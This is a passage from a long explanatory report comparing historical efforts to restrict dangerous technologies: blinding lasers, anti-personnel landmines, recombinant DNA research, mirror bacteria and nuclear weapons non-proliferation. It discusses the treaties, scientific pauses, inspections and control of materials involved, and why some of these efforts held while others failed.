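Other disputes have involved ships and aircraft. In April 1997, before the protocol took effect, a Canadian pilot and an American naval officer reported eye injuries after a helicopter flight to photograph a Russian merchant ship near the coast of Washington state. The Pentagon found that the officer's injuries were consistent with a laser but could not identify the source. In 2018 the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese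 ship of temporarily blinding some Filipino crew members with a military-grade laser. China said its sailors had used a hand-held speed detector and a laser pointer. In 2025 Britain accused a Russian spy ship of aiming lasers at British pilots.

None of these cases clearly violates the protocol. Most of the reported injuries were temporary, and a government can describe almost any device as a dazzler or a measuring instrument. The main prohibition appears to have held, but people still point lasers at other people's eyes.

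### How governments came to ban landmines

The 1980 convention already had a protocol limiting how armies could use mines, but by the 1990s the protocol had failed. The Norwegian Nobel Committee estimated in 1997 that more than 100 million anti-personnel mines were probably scattered across several continents. Negotiators trying to strengthen the protocol needed every state to agree, including the heaviest users of mines, and achieved only modest new limits.

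In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how small and middle-sized powers worked with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of campaign groups, and bypassed the United Nations' consensus rules. This kept opponents from blocking the treaty, but it could not bind countries that stayed out, including the United States, China, Russia and India.

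The Mine Ban Treaty, which took effect in March 1999, is much stricter than the laser protocol. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they cannot opt out of individual rules.

### Stockpiles, production and casualties

The treaty has had its clearest success with stockpiles. Global Rift, citing the campaign's annual Landmine Monitor report, says 94 countries have destroyed all their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. Production has also fallen. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and about a dozen still make them or reserve the right to. For years, even the large powers outside the treaty mostly avoided using the mines.

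Clearance has been slower. The number of countries with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, but have since risen. In 2025 mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people, or about 19 a day, the highest figure since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that about 84 per cent were civilians. At least 1,955 people died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026).

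These figures are a poor measure of how well members have kept their promises. They include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, and they miss many victims. About half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, and Syria, where civilians were returning to mined areas after the fall of the Assad government. The treaty could reduce the number of new mines, but it could not make old ones harmless or stop armies and rebel groups that had never accepted it from using mines.

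### The European withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia and said that its full-scale invasion of Ukraine had made them less secure. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, called this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. A few other countries have joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

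Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty while it is at war. Landmine Monitor (2025) describes this as unlawful under the treaty. Russia has used mines extensively during the invasion, and the Monitor found that Ukraine had used them too. In late 2024 the United States, which had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, agreed to supply some to Ukraine.

Finland joined the treaty only in 2012 and then destroyed more than a million mines. It now plans to buy a million new ones for €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). Finnish authorities say they will store the mines and lay them only in an emergency. Poland is also consulting manufacturers about large orders.

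Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals needlessly endanger civilians. The governments essentially reply that an invasion would endanger civilians more. Both risks are real, but the decision depends most on how much a minefield would deter or slow a Russian attack, which neither side can measure.

### Did timing or military value matter more?

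The laser ban may have held because it came early. No army depended on blinding lasers in 1995, so the Pentagon could cancel its rifle-mounted system before full production, and no government had to destroy a large stockpile or redesign its border defences. But armies had trained with mines, planned around them and stored them by the million, so mines had become entrenched in the way Collingridge described.

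But Sweden's early proposals to ban blinding lasers failed when the weapons seemed imaginary, and governments agreed to a ban only when two such weapons were nearly on sale. Early bans don't always last either. In 1899, before there were any military aeroplanes, governments meeting in The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons and other aircraft. Several major powers declined to renew it in 1907, and both sides bombed cities from the air in the First World War.

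The other explanation is that armies gave up little. A soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him, and the protocol allows lasers that dazzle people or damage cameras. In his announcement, Perry gave up one type of laser but defended military lasers in general as "absolutely vital". The forum post *What does it take to ban a thing?* quotes a blunt version of this argument, that militaries accept bans on weapons they do not need. This is a little overstated for lasers. The United States had paid for several programmes and did not drop its opposition to a ban until three weeks before the conference, so some officers evidently saw a use for them. Public pressure also made the weapons harder to keep.

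Finland is the best test in this pair, because the weapon and the treaty stayed the same while the country's view of landmines' military value changed. In *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* (2026), a study for the Swedish defence research agency FOI, Anna Savolainen examined why Finland gave up mines and then wanted them back. She found that the most important factor was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. The timing of the ban cannot explain that reversal. Savolainen also identified political changes in Finland and the United States, as well as demographic and economic pressures, so the case does not isolate the effect of military value. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty.

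Military value therefore explains more of the difference than timing does, but the two are connected. A weapon becomes more valuable to an army that has trained with it and built its plans around it, and an early ban prevents this. The laser ban has also faced an easier test, because no country facing invasion has had strong reason to think that blinding lasers would save it. The mine ban kept all its members for more than 25 years, until several decided that they needed mines to defend themselves and withdrew.

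Timing made a larger difference to what the weapons left behind. No army used blinding lasers, so they left nothing to clear. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British demining charity MAG, reports that deminers cleared 163 square kilometres of land in 2025. Ukraine alone lists about 132,000 square kilometres as potentially contaminated by mines and other explosives, although surveys will probably show that much of it is safe.

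Even so, the late ban has slowed the return to mines. Finland has no large stockpile to draw on. It hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and start production by 2028, but does not expect to receive the full order until the 2030s.

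## Gene splicing and mirror bacteria, halted by the scientists involved

Governments negotiated the bans on blinding lasers and landmines, but biologists have twice tried to restrict their own field before governments did. In July 1974, eleven scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments, most of which later resumed under safety rules. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards creating mirror bacteria, argued that nobody should create these organisms, which do not yet exist.

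### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar conference

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting out pieces of genetic material, often from different species, and joining them. A bacterium given this DNA copies it each time it divides and may also make the protein that an added gene encodes.

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and other biologists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg put the experiment off. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a much easier way to splice genes into bacteria, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts gene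 splicing, which needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories, with the wartime atomic bomb project, which officials ran at remote, secret sites.

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins that they lack in nature. The other would have linked DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The group urged caution about splicing in other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop. The letter had no legal force, but researchers largely complied.

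About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide which gene-splicing experiments could go ahead. They agreed that most of the work could proceed if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments, such as splicing genes from the deadliest germs, should stay on hold. Nobody could measure the risks, so the participants ranked experiments by informed guesswork. As a second safeguard, the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

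In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines for the scientists it supported. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful working habits, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment ranged from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, to EK3, a crippled strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed in animals. Scientists could trade one kind of protection for the other. To splice in random fragments of primate DNA, which might contain viruses able to infect people, they needed either P4 with moderately weakened bacteria or P3 with the weakest. The guidelines also prohibited six kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release of the altered organisms into the environment.

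### How the evidence changed the rules

The strict halt lasted about seven months and produced little new evidence. Scientists learned much more over the next few years, partly from work under the guidelines and partly from experiments that tested the feared risks directly.

In Britain, volunteers swallowed K-12, and the bacteria disappeared from their guts within days. Decades in the laboratory had left the strain poorly suited to living in people. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that splicing in genes would not turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic, because that requires many traits K-12 lacks. The same year, other researchers discovered that stretches of non-coding DNA interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so they were less likely than people had feared to make a harmful animal protein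 by accident.

NIH scientists then tested something close to the feared accident in a high-security laboratory in Maryland. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli*. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected.

The NIH loosened its guidelines in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments with K-12 required only ordinary laboratory precautions. The agency could do this fairly easily because the guidelines were conditions of its funding, not a statute. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

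Cities also set rules. When the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called a public hearing that evening. A local review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn, while the city council threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. In February 1977 the city allowed the research but went further than the federal rules by requiring a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the rules evidently did not drive it away.

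### Exaggerated fears and missing subjects

James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but came to regret it. He and other critics thought the scientists had frightened the public about dangers for which they had no evidence and burdened themselves with needless rules. The rules did hamper some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a British military laboratory, because the guidelines required maximum containment. The California company Genentech used synthetic DNA, which faced lighter requirements, and made human insulin first.

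The critics were right about K-12, but they relied on evidence that nobody had in 1974. The pause was short, it covered only some experiments, and the scientists could relax the rules once they had test results. Berg also argued in later essays that the open process, with journalists at the conference, had earned the public's trust.

The charge that the scientists left out weapons and ethics is harder to answer. At the start of the Asilomar conference, the biologist David Baltimore told participants that they would not discuss biological warfare or the genetic alteration of people. Berg replied in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that a meeting of a few days had to concentrate on immediate safety, and that the ethical questions were still far off. This defence is reasonable for gene therapy, which doctors did not attempt in approved trials until around 1990. It is weaker for weapons,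 because the Soviet Union had just started Biopreparat, a large secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop more dangerous germs. The Soviet Union had already signed an international treaty prohibiting such weapons, but the treaty had no inspections. The conference was about laboratory accidents, and its rules could not have stopped Biopreparat or any other government effort to cause harm.

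Issues in Science and Technology disputes the popular story that scientists successfully governed themselves. It describes Asilomar as a small part of a longer negotiation among officials, doctors and residents, and argues that voluntary halts by researchers have rarely if ever been enough. The pause depended on the goodwill of a fairly small profession, most of whose members wanted NIH money, and it gave the NIH and the cities time to write enforceable rules.

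### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite form. It would work internally like an ordinary bacterium, but its molecules would fit poorly with those of other organisms. Evolution could not produce one from existing organisms, because too many molecules would have to change form at once.

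According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life might be naturally contained because this mismatch would keep it from interacting with other organisms. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave a group of researchers a multimillion-dollar grant to design and build mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that Church and recipients of that grant later joined the call not to build them.

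Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) set out their reasons in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might miss molecules with reversed shapes. In experiments, mirror proteins have not reliably triggered antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear a mirror bacterium, the bacterium might multiply until it killed its host, even without the special adaptations that ordinary germs need. Animal and plant defences also depend on the handedness of molecules, so the same bacterium might infect many species.

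The mismatch could also protect mirror bacteria outside the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using some nutrients, but others have no handedness and are widely available. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the group had begun as sceptics, and they described their analysis as uncertain.

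The scientists did not think containment would make work on mirror bacteria safe. Researchers could make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, much as the NIH's weakened strains could not live outside the laboratory. But evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and accidents happen even in high-security laboratories. Making a safe strain would also show other people that mirror bacteria were possible and how to make them, and those people might leave out the safeguards. Doctors might have some drugs that worked in infected people, but nobody could treat whole forests and oceans.

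The researchers concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Like the strong form of the precautionary principle, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. The usual objection, that such a rule sacrifices large benefits, has less force here. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make many of them without a living organism. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, co-author Sebastian Oehm called mirror bacteria "not very useful, but very dangerous".

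Mirror organisms do have potential benefits, however. Participants in a January 2025 meeting, recorded in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), said that a key reason for wanting them is to mass-produce promising mirror molecules, some of which chemists cannot yet make on a large scale. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) suggests that better chemical methods could meet this need.

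### Disagreement about the danger

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would be so hard to fight. He points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. He also argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He thinks drug-resistant germs and new infections from animals are probably the greater threat.

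Other critics have noted that the sugars on the surface of a bacterium vary more in their handedness than proteins and DNA do, so an immune system might detect a whole mirror bacterium more easily than its proteins alone. The mismatch between mirror and ordinary molecules could also make the bacterium less harmful, because some germs cause disease by binding to particular molecules in the host's cells. Participants in the British meeting thought nobody knew how these effects would balance out.

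The disagreement over drugs is partly about scale. The WHO and participants at the British meeting both accepted that some existing antibiotics might work, though the WHO expected few would. Even if Perrin is right and doctors could cure human patients, this would do little for wild animals, crops or soil. His evidence on immunity matters more, because a strong natural response across many species would weaken the main reason for concern. But the studies used short chains of molecules, so they do not show how an animal would respond to a living, multiplying bacterium. The experiments behind the warning have the same limitation.

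Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, objects mainly to the timing. Zhu (2025) argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms lie far beyond current science. Zhu's group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest of its kind at the time, while a bacterium needs hundreds or thousands of different components. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Zhu thinks restricting basic research now would be as premature as banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He also argues that if such remote dangers justified a moratorium, dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science would too.

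Zhu has an interest in the outcome, since his group is trying to build part of the machinery of a mirror cell. But many of the people who signed the warning had similar interests and reached the opposite conclusion. They also agree with Zhu that the technology is distant. Adamala and colleagues put it at least a decade away, and others have estimated 10 to 30 years. The signatories see this as a reason to act, because no company or laboratory yet depends on mirror bacteria and a ban would disrupt little.

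### Where to draw the line

Hardly anyone in the debate defends building a mirror bacterium and releasing it. People disagree about which earlier steps to allow. Adamala and colleagues recommended these limits:

| Work | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Research intended to create a mirror organism | Not permitted, and funders should refuse to pay for it |
| A full mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell | Nobody should produce them |
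| Purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA | Consider monitoring them |
| Individual mirror molecules for drugs and research | No new restrictions |
| Most research on ordinary synthetic cells | Should continue |

The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, which lies between individual mirror molecules and the complete set of them. Ribosomes read a cell's genetic instructions and assemble proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins much faster than chemists can, which would help drug research but also bring a mirror cell closer. At a September 2025 workshop, described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one participant suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, while others said that large technical barriers could remain between it and a living organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British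 think tank, would prefer that nobody made one, but he could accept it if researchers never put it in a cell.

Zhu proposes a later checkpoint. Governments would wait until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, and then decide on rules for mirror organisms. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so he expects there would still be time. Everyone could recognise when the checkpoint had been reached, and scientists would know more by then. But governments would have to act quickly afterwards, and the ban on blinding lasers took effect in 1998, 12 years after Sweden and Switzerland had pressed for one at a Red Cross conference. Oehm also warns against drawing a line just before the final disaster, because crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk.

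### Meetings and official positions in 2025 and 2026

Scientists and officials met several times in the year after the warning. A statement signed at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar said that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. At a June conference in Paris, the chair of the Institut Pasteur's ethics committee said that scientists should not pursue research to create it. Meetings in Manchester and Washington followed. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in *Science* in September. The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

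The WHO said in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, but that individual mirror molecules were not a focus of concern. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called on countries to agree on red lines well before the technology becomes feasible. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, advised the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) also recommended starting work on laws and treaties now because they take so long.

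These statements are not binding. Ireland (2026) reported in *Danger in the mirror* that several American funders had said they would not pay for research to create mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on work that people might misuse. Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet agreed to a moratorium on research that leads directly to mirror life, which he considered an uncontroversial first step. The scientists who wrote the warning believed that nobody was trying to build a mirror bacterium. Refusing funds is a strong restraint while the work is expensive and needs rare skills, as it was for the NIH in the 1970s. It will be weaker if the cost falls, and it would not deter a government with a secret programme.

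### Why a mirror organism cannot be tested in the same way

The gene-splicing rules worked well partly because scientists could test their fears in small steps. They could begin with a weakened bacterium in a sealed laboratory, feed it to mice, and relax the precautions if nothing happened. An escaped bacterium would still have been a form of *E. coli*, which immune systems, viruses and antibiotics could attack.

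Scientists can also take some early steps with mirror life. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has offered grants for research on how the immune system responds to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, without creating the bacteria or anything close to them. Its first computer simulations suggested that few existing antibiotics would be effective. This is what Fisher and Hanemann called independent learning, because no one has to take the irreversible step to get the information. If the tests show a strong immune response in many kinds of animals and plants, the case for a ban will weaken.

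But the most important questions concern how a living mirror organism would grow, evolve and compete in the wild. Participants in the British meeting concluded, "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being." Researchers could expose mice to the first mirror bacterium in a sealed laboratory, but that would reveal little about how it would behave in soil or the sea. Somebody would also have to work out how to make the organism, and then make it. If the fears were correct, one accident or one imitator could then cause the harm that the experiment was meant to investigate.

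## Nuclear weapons, slowed by control of materials

Unlike mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, the atomic bomb already existed when governments began discussing how to control it. The United States tested one in July 1945 and used two more to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Governments could then try to persuade the United States to give up its bombs, or try to stop other countries from building their own. The second policy is called non-proliferation.

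A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is of this kind. A country can either enrich uranium, which means raising that share, or reprocess used uranium fuel from a reactor, which means separating out the plutonium. Both require large, specialised plants.

### The 1946 plans for international ownership

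In January 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity agency, chaired the group, and its leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They first tried to design an inspection system, and all agreed that inspection alone would fail.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explained why inspection alone could not reliably enforce a promise not to build bombs. Producing atomic energy for electricity involves mostly the same steps as producing it for bombs, so a country could do much of the work legally and then break its promise. An enrichment plant of one common type might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors could not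 search for a factory that used a process they had never heard of. Few talented people would want the job, and countries that suspected their rivals of cheating would be tempted to cheat too.

The consultants were hopeful because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. They noted that control would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, which is close to the world Bostrom later imagined. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into fissile material. It would also run every mine, refinery and plant that produced fissile material. Any country that did this work itself would be breaking the rules, and if it were caught, the others would have time to respond.

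Countries could still run power reactors on fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that no such treatment is technically possible, although people believed it was at the time. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a large advantage if the system collapsed.

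President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate, and Baruch presented a tougher version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His version left mining and refining to private companies and added penalties that no country could veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee to eliminate its bombs once the authority could ensure that no other country was able to build one.

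Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted on Baruch's plan on 31 December, ten members supported it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

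### Why the 1946 plans failed

Baruch and Gromyko argued most about the veto, but it probably mattered little. Acheson and other critics noted that if a great power broke the agreement, the others could threaten war whatever the Security Council decided. The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States kept its bombs, which would have let the Americans learn what they wanted and then withdraw. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet military secrets.

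Neither government wanted an agreement enough to take these risks. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying 40 years later that Stalin would never have given it up. American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and most thought they had plenty of time before the Soviet Union built its own. Houghton, who studied American atomic intelligence, found a consensus that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

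Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. An earlier approach to the Soviet Union might have had a better chance. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the project and start negotiating before the bomb was ready, but they did not. However, Stalin already had spies inside the project and might have wanted his own bomb anyway.

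### Design secrets spread quickly

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before anyone had a bomb. From 1939, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to hold back papers on fission, the splitting of atoms that powers a nuclear bomb, and some journals agreed. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible, and pressed their government to act.

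After Hiroshima, the US government published an official account of how it had developed the bomb. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the American project, also gave Soviet agents details of the bomb's design. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that he saved the Soviet Union between six months and two years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the Soviet programme, estimated that all the spies together saved one or two years at most. He adds in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) that Soviet workers still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium themselves.

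In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested how much secrecy still protected bomb designs. In the Nth Country Experiment, it hired two young physicists to try to design a bomb using only public information and some computing help. A third joined later. According to the National Security Archive, which has published the declassified records, the conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes this as an official finding that there were essentially no design secrets left. But the physicists worked on paper and did not have to obtain fissile material.

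### Fissile material was harder to get

The United States first tried to control uranium ore. From 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, worked with Britain to secretly buy up rights to deposits around the world. In a letter of 3 December 1945, Groves estimated that the two countries and their partners controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of producing countries. He thought the Soviet Union could probably not use its own poor deposits unless it disregarded cost completely.

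Stalin was willing to do that. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how Soviet geologists searched for new deposits while most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948 the mines were producing enough for industrial-scale enrichment. Uranium ore was a weak chokepoint because it could be found in too many places.

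Enrichment and reprocessing have been better chokepoints. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay that mostly disputes comparisons between the two technologies, Klyman and Piliero (2024) note that few countries could enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on an industrial scale. Other governments can also fairly easily notice large shipments of reactors, fuel or centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. But Klyman and Piliero overstate the separation between peaceful and military work when they describe a hard line, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can keep enriching it to bomb grade, as the 1946 consultants feared.

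Designs for uranium enrichment plants have leaked too. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, but Pakistan still needed years to buy components and build a working plant. Khan later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya bought designs and many of the parts but never got a plant running.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

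The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Any member can leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its departure in 2003.

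The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Governments declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors check the records, measure the material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They cannot stop a country from taking material for a bomb, but they try to detect this soon enough for other governments to act. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to its 2025 report on Iran.

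Inspectors originally concentrated on sites that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that 137 countries had both a full inspection agreement and the protocol. The agency was confident that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. In another 61, it could confirm this only for declared material because it was still checking whether they had any more.

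Exporting countries also restrict sales. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions on sales of nuclear fuel and equipment. A separate 1987 agreement restricts exports of missiles that could carry a bomb.

These measures work best in combination. A government that takes uranium from a declared plant risks detection by inspectors. If it builds a secret plant instead, it needs specialised parts. Exporters may refuse to sell these, and buying them may alert intelligence agencies. Either route takes longer than it would without controls, which gives other countries more time to negotiate or impose sanctions. The treaty also makes the attempt a violation of international law, which helps those countries agree on a response.

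This system is much weaker than the one the consultants proposed in 1946. Countries still own their enrichment plants, and the system relies heavily on inspection. It has still worked better than the consultants expected of such a system.

### Kennedy's warning and the actual count

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts only ten countries that have ever built nuclear weapons, although dozens have had the ability to make or acquire them. Nine countries have them today.

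| Outcome | Countries |
|---|---|
| Built nuclear weapons before the treaty | United States (first test 1945), Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960), China (1964), Israel (undeclared, probably by 1967) |
| Built them later, outside the treaty | India (first test 1974), South Africa (no confirmed test), Pakistan (1998) |
| Joined the treaty, then left and tested a weapon | North Korea (2006) |
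| Gave up weapons they had built or inherited | South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
| Ended weapons programmes or serious preparations, some under heavy pressure | Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil, Iraq, Libya |

South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed, and sent them to Russia.

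The gap between Kennedy's numbers and the actual count does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, so he had reason to emphasise how bad things could get, and many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one.

### Security guarantees and lack of demand

Some scholars think this lack of demand, together with American promises to defend allies, did more than the treaty to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build them but relied on American protection. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that countries with such guarantees were less likely to seek their own weapons. Sweden had no formal guarantee, but after years of weapons research it decided it was better off without a bomb.

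But security guarantees did not always remove the demand for nuclear weapons. Britain and France built them despite their alliance with the United States. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. South Korea stopped after American officials threatened to cut their support and pressed it to cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant. Controlling access to the plant gave the United States time to use the influence it had through the alliance.

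There is also evidence that the treaty itself helps. Countries with little interest in nuclear weapons may be the most willing to sign, which would make the treaty look more effective than it is. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue the weapons. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States since the late 1970s. People tend to overlook these successes because the deterred countries never start a programme.

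Low demand probably explains why most countries never tried to build a bomb. American security guarantees were especially important for rich allies, which could have built one quickly. Control of materials mattered more for countries that did try. Inspections can also reduce demand, because a country has less reason to build a bomb if it can see that its neighbour is not building one. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

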